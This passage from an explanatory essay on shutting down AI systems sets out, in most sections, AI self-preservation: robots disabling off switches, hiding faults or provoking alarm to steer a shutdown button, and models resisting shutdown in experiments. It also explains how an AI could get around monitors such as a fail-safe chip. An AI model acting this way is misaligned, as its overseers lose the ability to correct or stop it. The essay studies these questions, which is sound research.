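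Sienicki and Sienicki also note that people may hesitate to switch off a system they depend on. A hospital whose robots deliver medicines might tolerate worrying behaviour for longer than a restaurant whose robot only dances. They recommend keeping an independent fallback, such as enough hospital staff to carry the medicines. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often shutdown would fail. They accept that an off switch is practical and effective in many settings, and that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

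### What accident records cannot test

Faults, human mistakes and intruders caused the harm in these records, and no robot is known to have hurt anyone to pursue a goal of its own. Infobae likewise attributes the viral cases to technical failures and programming errors, not to any decision by the robot.

Engineers have no real example of a robot planning a murder on which to test Kaku's chip. They could run the chip on ordinary robots and count its false alarms, but they could not learn from accident records how many murderous plans it would miss. The absence of such plans so far is also weak evidence about the robots Kaku has in mind, because a machine that only repeats a dance routine could not have planned a murder.

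The records are most useful as evidence of how people behave around robots. People climb through gaps in fences, press the wrong button and let children stand too close, and they will probably still do this when robots are more intelligent. But the robots in these accidents did nothing to prevent people from stopping them. When three restaurant workers held a dancing robot until they could turn it off, it kept marching on the spot without pulling away.

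## Proofs about recognising a dangerous program

Nobody has a murderous robot on which to test Kaku's chip. A mathematical proof that a detector recognises every dangerous program would let people trust it before the first dangerous robot existed, but computer scientists have proved that no program can recognise dangerous programs perfectly. Their proof is sound and quite short, though it rules out less than some of the publicity for it suggested.

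### The checker that cannot exist

Suppose a company sells a perfect harm-checker. A customer gives it the code of any program, and after a finite time it answers "harmful" or "harmless" and is never wrong. A hostile programmer could then write a program that works like this:

1. It copies its own code from the computer's memory.
2. It runs the harm-checker on that copy.
3. If the answer is "harmless", it hurts someone. If the answer is "harmful", it stops without doing anything.

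Either answer is wrong, so the checker isn't perfect. The same trick works against any other checker, so a perfect one cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book's entry and does the opposite.

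The company could make the hostile program much harder to write by keeping the checker's code secret, because the program has to contain that code. But the checker would still give the wrong answer for that program, even if no one ever wrote it.

Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Running the program answers the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day or never. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Computers have found no such number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single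 program can answer it correctly in every case.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies whenever the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, so whether a program will ever attack anyone is undecidable. Checking whether its code contains the word "attack" is still easy, because that is a question about the text.

### What Alfonseca and colleagues proved

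*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to machines smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It lists safeguards that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed, including a "tripwire" that automatically shuts down an AI if it becomes too dangerous, as Kaku's chip is meant to do.

The proof takes any program and adds an instruction at the end that harms people, so the new program harms people only if the original one finishes. A robot running the search for an even number, for example, might calculate for ever, but it would hit someone if it found the number. A perfect harm-checker could determine whether this would happen. It could therefore solve the halting problem for any program, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

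This shows that no checker is right about all programs. To reach a conclusion about a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one instruction that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the "containment problem" of stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. The requirement to let it act is essential, because switching off every robot would prevent all harm by robots.

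The claim became more modest over time. An early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version referred instead to "total containment", and added that approximate checkers might get the error rate as low as anyone likes, but not to zero. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which doesn't follow from the theorem, because people control many things whose behaviour they cannot perfectly predict. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds superintelligent machines.

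### The robot and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had already used the halting problem to show that a robot can't always recognise the right thing to do. In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its complete code. The software might someday direct a train onto a track where people are working. A robot has to decide whether to detain the engineer, and should let her go if the software is safe. The robot has all the information it needs and there is a right answer, but no program can find that answer in every such case.

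The engineer then promises that her software always finishes quickly. Checking whether it is safe can still require solving the halting problem. Suppose the software contains a second program, and nobody knows whether that program ever finishes. Each time the software receives a series of signals, it counts them and runs the second program for that number of steps. It sends the train towards the workers only if the second program finishes within those steps. Every run is short, but some series of signals leads to a disaster if and only if the second program eventually finishes. Software that always halts can therefore still be impossible to check if its inputs can be of any length.

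Despite their theorem, Englert and colleagues recommended requiring makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. They also worried that a government might use the theorem to excuse a war crime by calling a robot's mistake "provably unavoidable". That would be a poor excuse, since the government could have chosen not to use a weapon without such a proof.

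### What the theorem leaves possible

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a robot maker needs a proof about one controller, and can write it to make the proof as easy as possible.

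CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, since its designers could prevent that. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that this restriction would make the machine useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but a warehouse robot doesn't have to solve those. Still, the assumption looks less far-fetched than it did in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. A robot built around such an agent would need a separate, simpler controller that limits what those programs can make its motors do.

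Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before they stop. Whether an arbitrary program is a busy beaver is undecidable. When their article appeared, about 40 programs with just five internal states were still unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. An undecidable problem can therefore be solved completely for programs up to a given size, but this solution took decades and covers only programs vastly simpler than a robot's software.

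Another option is to let the checker answer "unknown". The hostile program hurts someone only if the checker calls it harmless, so if the answer is "unknown", the program does nothing and the checker has made no mistake. A cautious owner would run only programs that the checker calls harmless, and would therefore reject some harmless ones. This limitation is permanent, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any fixed, reliable system of proof, however much computing power it has. Still, a programmer whose harmless code gets the answer "unknown" can often rewrite it so that the checker accepts it.

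Englert and colleagues warn that an accuracy figure based on these false alarms, such as 99 per cent, can mislead, because there are infinitely many programs and what counts as "most" of them depends on how one lists them.

Kaku's chip would monitor the robot at work, so it wouldn't have to predict everything the robot will ever do, an advantage the theorem doesn't cover. In the example of the robot searching for an even number, the chip could let the search run and cut the power just before the harmful instruction. That is easy only because the instruction is labelled as harmful in the proof. A real robot sends currents to its motors, and the same currents that tighten a bolt on a ladder can loosen it. To prevent the ladder from collapsing a week later, the chip would have to detect the danger while the robot was still turning the bolt.

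### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input, so it always finishes. If its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle try every possible input and check whether each output is acceptable.

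In practice there are far too many inputs to check them all. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 points, about as coarse as what the honeybees saw in their maze, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. That is more than 10¹²⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Melo and colleagues mention a shortcut, dividing the inputs into regions in each of which the network follows one simple formula, but large networks have enormous numbers of regions too.

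Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, which they call a judge. The judge examines each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless substitute. This slows the system and sometimes makes it less accurate, since the substitute may not be a useful answer. They also assume that an acceptable output always exists. For a chatbot, this could be a refusal to answer, but a robot that starts to slip while carrying a patient downstairs may have no harmless option.

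Another problem is that an AI agent runs its model in a loop, with each result affecting the next step, so the whole process might never end even though every step does. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This would also defeat the trick with the railway software, because a machine that runs for a limited time can receive only a limited number of signals. But if the owner restarts the robot every morning with its memory intact, the counter has to continue from the day before, or the limit no longer applies. The robot would eventually use up its steps and need replacing, which Melo and colleagues compare to biological mortality.

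They also suggest giving the machine a penalty for running that grows until stopping is always the better choice. This works only if the machine decides by weighing that penalty, whereas a counter would stop it whatever it decides.

Every real computer has finite memory, so in theory someone could check all of its possible states. The Jetson Thor robot computer has 128 gigabytes of memory, or about a trillion bits, and therefore 2 to the power of a trillion possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of states to about 2⁸⁰, which would still take an enormous amount of work to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even for finite computers, no method can be infallible, cover every case and run in a reasonable time all at once.

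Melo and colleagues say that a machine that halts is not necessarily safe. A robot can kill someone and then halt on schedule. Their proposal makes it possible to check a machine against the judge's standard, but they do not specify how to write it.

### What engineers can prove about a robot

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step of the proof. It works best when the specification is about positions, speeds and forces. *Safe Control of Second-Order Systems with Linear Constraints* (2025) describes a two-jointed arm that must stay within a set boundary. The ordinary controller moves the arm across that boundary. A safety filter makes the smallest change to each command that will keep the arm inside, and the proof covers every movement allowed by the equations that describe the arm. With more cautious settings,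 the filter needs less force from the motors, but the arm moves more slowly.

A digital controller reads its sensors only at intervals, so an arm might cross the boundary and come back between two readings. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) proves that a system stays within its limits at all times, including between readings.

Other methods protect people moving near the robot. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of judging what robots do. In one experiment, Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff trained a simulated arm next to a simulated person whose movements came from recordings of real people. A safety layer allowed an action only if the arm could still stop completely before the person could reach it. The distance formula for light curtains uses the same reasoning, but here the computer repeats the calculation for every action. The layer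 also helped the arm learn, because training no longer kept ending in collisions.

Another method considers only movements that end with the robot braking to a stop. If the robot can't find a safe next movement, it finishes the one it has already checked and stays put. Every plan therefore ends in a safe state, at least for robots that are safe when standing still. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, so the robot sometimes rejects a safe movement.

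Proofs about neural networks usually have to be narrow. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) includes a specification for a network that corrects for wind. The specification requires the output to stay within a stated limit for every pair of sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25, but it does not cover readings outside that range. Wan and colleagues also describe a safety filter whose proof applies to an exact mathematical function. Their experiments used a neural network that approximated this function, and they did not verify the approximation.

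Proving anything about even a small part of a humanoid takes a lot of work. A walking robot has to estimate its tilt in order to balance. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof that, from any starting point in a certain set, the error in one such estimate settles towards one of exactly two values. The researchers first had to formalise basic results about differential equations that the proof software lacked. The proof doesn't show that the robot will stay upright, let alone that it will be careful with people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to reduce the labour of writing such proofs, but this wouldn't help with deciding what to prove.

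### Why "will not harm anyone" is harder

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a safety guarantee requires a specification of what the system must do or avoid, a model of the world it acts in, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. For a robot arm that must stay inside a boundary, the specification is a few inequalities and the model is a set of equations for the joints.

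A specification that forbids harm would need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. A robot nurse that gives an injection hurts the patient to help her. A kitchen robot that hands a cook a knife has contributed to any cut that follows, but most people wouldn't blame it. Asimov's First Law also covers harm that a robot allows by doing nothing, so a verifier would have to compare what happened with everything the robot could have done instead. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't deal with properties like these, which depend on meaning and can't readily be expressed in mathematics.

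The world model is just as difficult. It doesn't have to be complete, and engineers can make up for what they don't know by assuming the worst. They can assume that a person near a robot arm might move in any direction at top speed, and the arm can still do useful work. But if a robot nurse's model assumed that any pill might poison any patient, the nurse could never hand out medicine.

The robot also has to detect where people are. Wan and colleagues describe a set of safety rules that a computer checks against the exact positions of objects in a simulation. A real robot has to estimate those positions from its cameras, and if it misses someone, it can follow a proven rule about keeping its distance and still run into that person.

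Like Digit's rule of stopping or sitting down near people, a proven boundary works whatever the robot's goal, provided the robot can't tamper with the controller. But it prevents only the harms that engineers thought to specify. An arm that never comes within half a metre of a patient could still switch off her ventilator. Engineers could forbid that too, but a chip meant to catch every harmful plan would have to rely on detectors that work only statistically.

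## Proofs about whether a machine will accept being switched off

Even a detector that recognises every dangerous plan is useless once the robot has disconnected it. Kaku doesn't expect robots to evade their fail-safes for centuries. Several computer scientists and philosophers think a machine could have a reason to evade them as soon as it understands that it has an off switch, and they have tried to prove when it would act on that reason. When they write that a machine wants something, they mean only that it acts as if it did.

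### The argument for staying on

In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that even a chess robot could be harmful, because without very careful design it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He was responding to an earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots, who had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. In a later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this argument to friends, although adults at his lectures had stood up red-faced and screamed at him.

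Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argues that a sufficiently intelligent coffee robot would disable its off switch as a step towards fetching the coffee, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) quotes this argument in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Russell thinks the same holds for curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi and almost any other definite goal.

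The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, but it does make some assumptions:

1. The machine chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. It knows that people can switch it off, and it can do something about it. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the counterexample of MuZero, a game-playing program that almost certainly knows nothing about its off switch and couldn't interfere with it.
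3. Its goal goes better if it stays on. A robot that only wants somebody to fetch the coffee loses nothing if a second robot takes over.
4. It has no other goal that outweighs this one.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) concentrates on the last assumption. A machine may have many goals, and one that wants both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's wishes may do better overall by shutting down when she asks. He also points out that a reason to stay on is very different from a reason to stay on while causing a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a machine might have. For example, a robot that killed its owner to stop her from switching it off could no longer bring her coffee.

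Today's AI agents meet some of these assumptions. Their language models were trained on a great deal of text about how people shut computers down, and an agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to interfere with a shutdown. Its goal is harder to identify. Conitzer notes that a language model's output depends on its training as well as its prompt. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so the argument describes something that can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

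### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2016) looked for a kind of machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They imagine a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. They measure what she wants by utility, a number for how much someone prefers an outcome. The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its switch, it can switch itself off, for a utility of 0, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game in which the action's value is first set by chance and only the person learns it.

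Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so letting her decide yields 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, she allows only four-fifths of the good actions and lets through a fifth of the bad ones. Letting her decide then yields 4.8 − 1.6, or 3.2, and is still the best option. The last column repeats the calculation for a robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good.

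| What the robot does | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets a faultless person decide | 6 | 9.5 |
| Lets a person decide who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The robot that is 95 per cent sure would still defer to a faultless person, but not to the one who errs, because acting yields 8.5 and asking her only 7.4. With these numbers, the robot lets her decide when its confidence is between one-third and eight-ninths. Below that range it switches itself off, and above that range it acts without asking her.

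Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version for a person who never makes mistakes. Deferring to her is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the robot learns about what she wants from her decision. If something switched the robot off at random, it would learn nothing, and waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

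For a person who makes mistakes, they assumed that errors become rarer as more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to defer is then

σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures how unsure the robot is. R measures how closely the person's choices follow the true value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is very sure has a small σ² and will defer only to someone with good judgement. Sometimes a robot should not defer at all. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

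Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain about what its owner wants, because a robot with no information about her wishes is no use to her. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from, so it would be greater for a household robot with thousands of possible actions than for a machine with two.

Kaku's chip could take the person's place in this game. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of its plan would leave the chip alone only if the chip made the wrong decision less than about one time in ten. False alarms would therefore give even a well-meaning robot a reason to remove the chip. But the game covers only a robot whose sole aim is to serve the person, and Kaku worries most about robots with plans of their own.

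### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In 2018 the researcher Ryan Carey objected that the result depends on the programmers having given the robot the right beliefs to start with. If they make a mistake in how it represents what people might want, the robot may learn nothing from an order to shut down and so have no reason to obey. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the example completely certain that its action is worth +10. It then expects 10 from acting and 8 from asking the person who errs one time in five. When she reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that she is making a mistake, because no evidence can change a belief that starts at 100 per cent.

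This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey argued for machines whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the program works. The safety relay in a factory robot relies on a similar principle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only by letting her use the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. In 2025 the philosopher Sven Neth added that a machine might not value new information in the way the proof requires, or might doubt that it would learn people's real preferences from them.

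People can't verify that today's language models meet the game's assumptions. Developers train them on human ratings, which carry information about what people want, but nobody has found a part of a model that holds probabilities about its user's wishes and updates them when she reaches for the switch. If a model defers to people, it does so because of what it learned in training, and the theorem can't guarantee that it will continue to.

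### Utility indifference

Another approach is to design a machine that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, examined this idea a year before the off-switch game. Armstrong had devised the technique. The paper calls a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The machine should also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and ensure that any new machines it builds are corrigible too.

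They already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would have no doubt about the mistaken instruction itself, so it might resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The simplest way to make a robot accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is a problem. Suppose the robot's normal work is worth 10 units of utility and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The robot can give up 1 unit to hide its faults, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or to cause alarm, which raises it to 90 per cent.

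- If the reward for shutting down is 4, behaving normally yields 7 and hiding the faults yields 8.5, so the robot hides them.
- If the reward is 20, behaving normally yields 15 and causing alarm yields 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such a robot might do deliberate harm to get people to press the button.
- If the reward is 10, behaving normally yields 10 and both tricks yield less.

The balance holds only while the robot's work is worth 10. If the robot wins a lottery and can achieve much more, it has a reason to protect itself again.

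Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, keeps adjusting the reward. If someone presses the button, the robot gets its ordinary reward for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (expected utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected reward for shutting down if somebody does)

The two cases therefore always have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind shuts down when someone presses the button, and won't give up even the smallest amount of value to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, the robot behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody ever would.

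That last property keeps the 2015 version from meeting one of the aims listed in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the technique. The aim is that the machine should want to keep its switch working even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues imagine a robot that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The robot could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but that takes a little extra work, and a robot that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to do it. For the same reason, it wouldn't go to any trouble to repair a broken button.

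The technique also gives the robot a reason to press its own button. Suppose the robot gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction gives the robot the same amount when the arm does press, so its expected utility is 10 either way. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A robot that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever an outcome was bad for it, so that people would press the button.

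They thought that calculating the correction differently might fix the coin problem, but that the building-site problem was harder. They also noted that someone has to define shutting down, which could mean dropping the controls of a crane at once or spending days taking down a half-finished wall. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt count a shutdown problem as solved only if the person's expected utility is at least zero, and count the machine as off only if any agents it has created are off too. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt also require the machine to keep people well enough informed to know when to ask for a shutdown, and to make sure that shutting down causes no harm.

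Today's systems don't meet the assumptions behind utility indifference. The method requires an explicit utility function, to which engineers can add the correction, and a way to calculate both expected values. A trained neural network contains billions of numbers, and nobody knows which of them, if any, amount to a utility function.

The 2015 paper does contain an objection that applies directly to Kaku's chip. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever machine may get around barriers that look solid to its makers. They compare this to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating element. Kaku's chip is like the refrigerator. But if nobody knows how to build a robot that never forms a murderous plan, the chip may still be better than nothing.

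### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error might come to avoid its off switch without thinking about survival. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it gets nothing. A trip outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever it could.

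Their solution has two parts. First, the interruption should take over the robot's controls and make it go indoors, so that the learning program treats this as one of the robot's own actions rather than a feature of the world. Second, the robot must learn in a way that ignores those forced actions. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this. It judges a move by the best thing the robot could do next, which after going outside is to carry a box. Another method, Sarsa, judges the move by what the robot actually does next, including the forced return indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safe in this sense and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safe with a small change, so that it learns from the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted.

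The interruption could also start automatically, for example when the robot gets too close to a cliff, so the result could apply to a chip like Kaku's. But the proof requires the robot to keep exploring every situation, so the button must sometimes fail on purpose while the robot is learning. In one schedule that the proof allows, the chance of failure is one divided by the square root of the number of times the robot has been in that situation. The button would have a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit, and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. That risk may be acceptable for a robot that sorts boxes, but not for one that is about to hurt someone.

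The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of situations and that the robot can always get from any one of them to any other. The second assumption is false for a robot that can break itself or kill somebody. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result in a much larger class of environments, but for an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Both proofs assume that the robot's reward is correct, so they address how to keep a useful robot from learning to avoid interruptions, but not what to do about a robot that has the wrong goal.

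Few advanced systems of 2026 fit these conditions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly, without a table of estimated values, can be made safe in the same way. Developers generally use such methods for the trial-and-error part of training language models. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signal, a condition that a language model that has read about off switches does not meet.

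Orseau and Armstrong also considered a robot whose owner switches it off at two o'clock every night. Ideally it would prepare, for instance by finishing a job or putting down what it was carrying. A robot that learns as if no interruption will ever happen has no reason to prepare, so they thought this case might need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues had studied machines that maximise a utility function, and Thornley wanted results for a wider class of agents. He defined the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

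His First Theorem is about an agent that can influence the button. If it leaves the button alone, there is some chance, say 50 per cent, that a person will press it. The agent can also try to prevent this, which might lower the chance to 10 per cent, or try to cause it, which might raise the chance to 90 per cent. The theorem states that an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will always choose to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what will happen if someone presses it will always choose to cause it. Thornley assumes that:

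1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. Its preferences are consistent, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes better.
4. It doesn't care if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step.
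6. It cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The theorem matters only if agents often care whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that they will, because an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually prefer one outcome to the other. Under the Third Theorem, a patient agent will give something up now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Patience helps a robot finish a long job, but it also makes the robot harder to switch off.

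Thornley doesn't conclude that the problem is impossible to solve. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, designers have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so they can use the theorems as a list of conditions to consider. On a quick inspection, he found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

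### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad replies to the First Theorem with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told. The dog prefers to eat the thing until he asks, and then it prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down.

A request could change the agent's choice in two ways. As in the off-switch game, it is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that wants good results should become less confident in its plan. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, which would make tampering with the button worse after a request than without one, and the sixth condition would no longer hold. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering, and that nobody can yet build a machine that always does what people want. Thorstad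 answers that a machine can fall far short of that and still not cause a catastrophe after people have urgently told it to stop.

The disagreement is about how badly a machine's goals might go wrong. Thorstad's reply works for a robot that broadly cares about people but has made a mistake. A robot that is planning a murder gives little weight to at least one person's wishes, so it is unlikely to accept being switched off just because someone asks. Thornley's theorem describes that robot better, but neither the theorem nor Thorstad's reply shows how likely anyone is to build one.

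Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about machines that meet a situation unlike anything in their training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that a machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each goal that favours shutting down in the new situation, they construct others that favour staying on, by swapping the value of being off with the value of some state that the machine can keep returning to. If there are ten such states, goals that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown ten to one. Thorstad objects that trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one.

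He is right that current models carry over much of what they learn, so they don't fit the assumption of equally likely goals. It is less clear whether they fit Thornley's conditions, which require settled preferences. A language model may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model with inconsistent preferences, but that wouldn't make the model safe, because it might still tamper with the button on some occasions.

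The theorems show only that agents of certain kinds will tamper with the button. Perez goes somewhat further. He takes this research to show that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the machine, and he bases his legal case for outside controls partly on that reading. Still, no method in this literature has been proved to work for the systems companies build, which is a good enough reason for a regulator to want a switch outside the machine.

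### Robots that don't mind how long they last

Thornley has since proposed a remedy in which an agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The agent could prefer an hour in which it fetches ten coffees to an hour in which it fetches two, but it would have no preference between any one-hour course of events and any two-hour one. It would then have no reason to use any resources to delay its shutdown.

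Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better. Someone exactly indifferent between tea and coffee should choose the tea if it comes with a free biscuit, but someone who can't decide between two careers usually won't be swayed by a biscuit. Similarly, an agent with a preferential gap between a short life and a long one doesn't start to resist shutdown just because the long life gets slightly better.

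In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested a way to train such agents. According to Thorstad, they used simple grid worlds in which an agent collects coins and can move onto a button that makes the game last longer. Their training method rewards the agent for collecting coins efficiently in a game of any given length and for varying the length at random. They score an agent's neutrality by

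−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

which is highest when every possible length is equally likely. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer game scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its game. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred. An ordinary agent would always press the button and collect a hundred coins. The neutral agent would press it half the time and collect 50.5 on average, yet it would get a perfect score for usefulness. The loss grows without limit as the long game's reward increases. He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he would be better off with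 the money whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

This drawback could be a problem for a robot that has to keep itself running. It might not recharge before a long job, because it would have no preference between a full day's work and a morning that ends with a flat battery. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises a separate objection, that the agent would treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, and so could make plans for the case in which the command fails. The paper proposes changing a machine's goal so that the machine accepts updates to that goal, and claims that this works even for a machine that knows it exists.

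*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which a robot tries to serve a person, and lets the robot block the instruction or cause its own shutdown. One of its requirements is that the robot's preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, whereas with ordinary numbers, enough coins could outweigh obedience.

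The evidence for Thornley's remedy consists largely of small experiments. An agent in a grid world has a few possible moves and plays a game of known length, whereas a humanoid robot could work for any length of time and have many ways to affect how long. The remedy's central assumption is that an agent is neutral about how long it runs. Today's commercial models don't meet it, because their developers train them to finish tasks and have no general reason to make them neutral.

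### A machine that wants to be off

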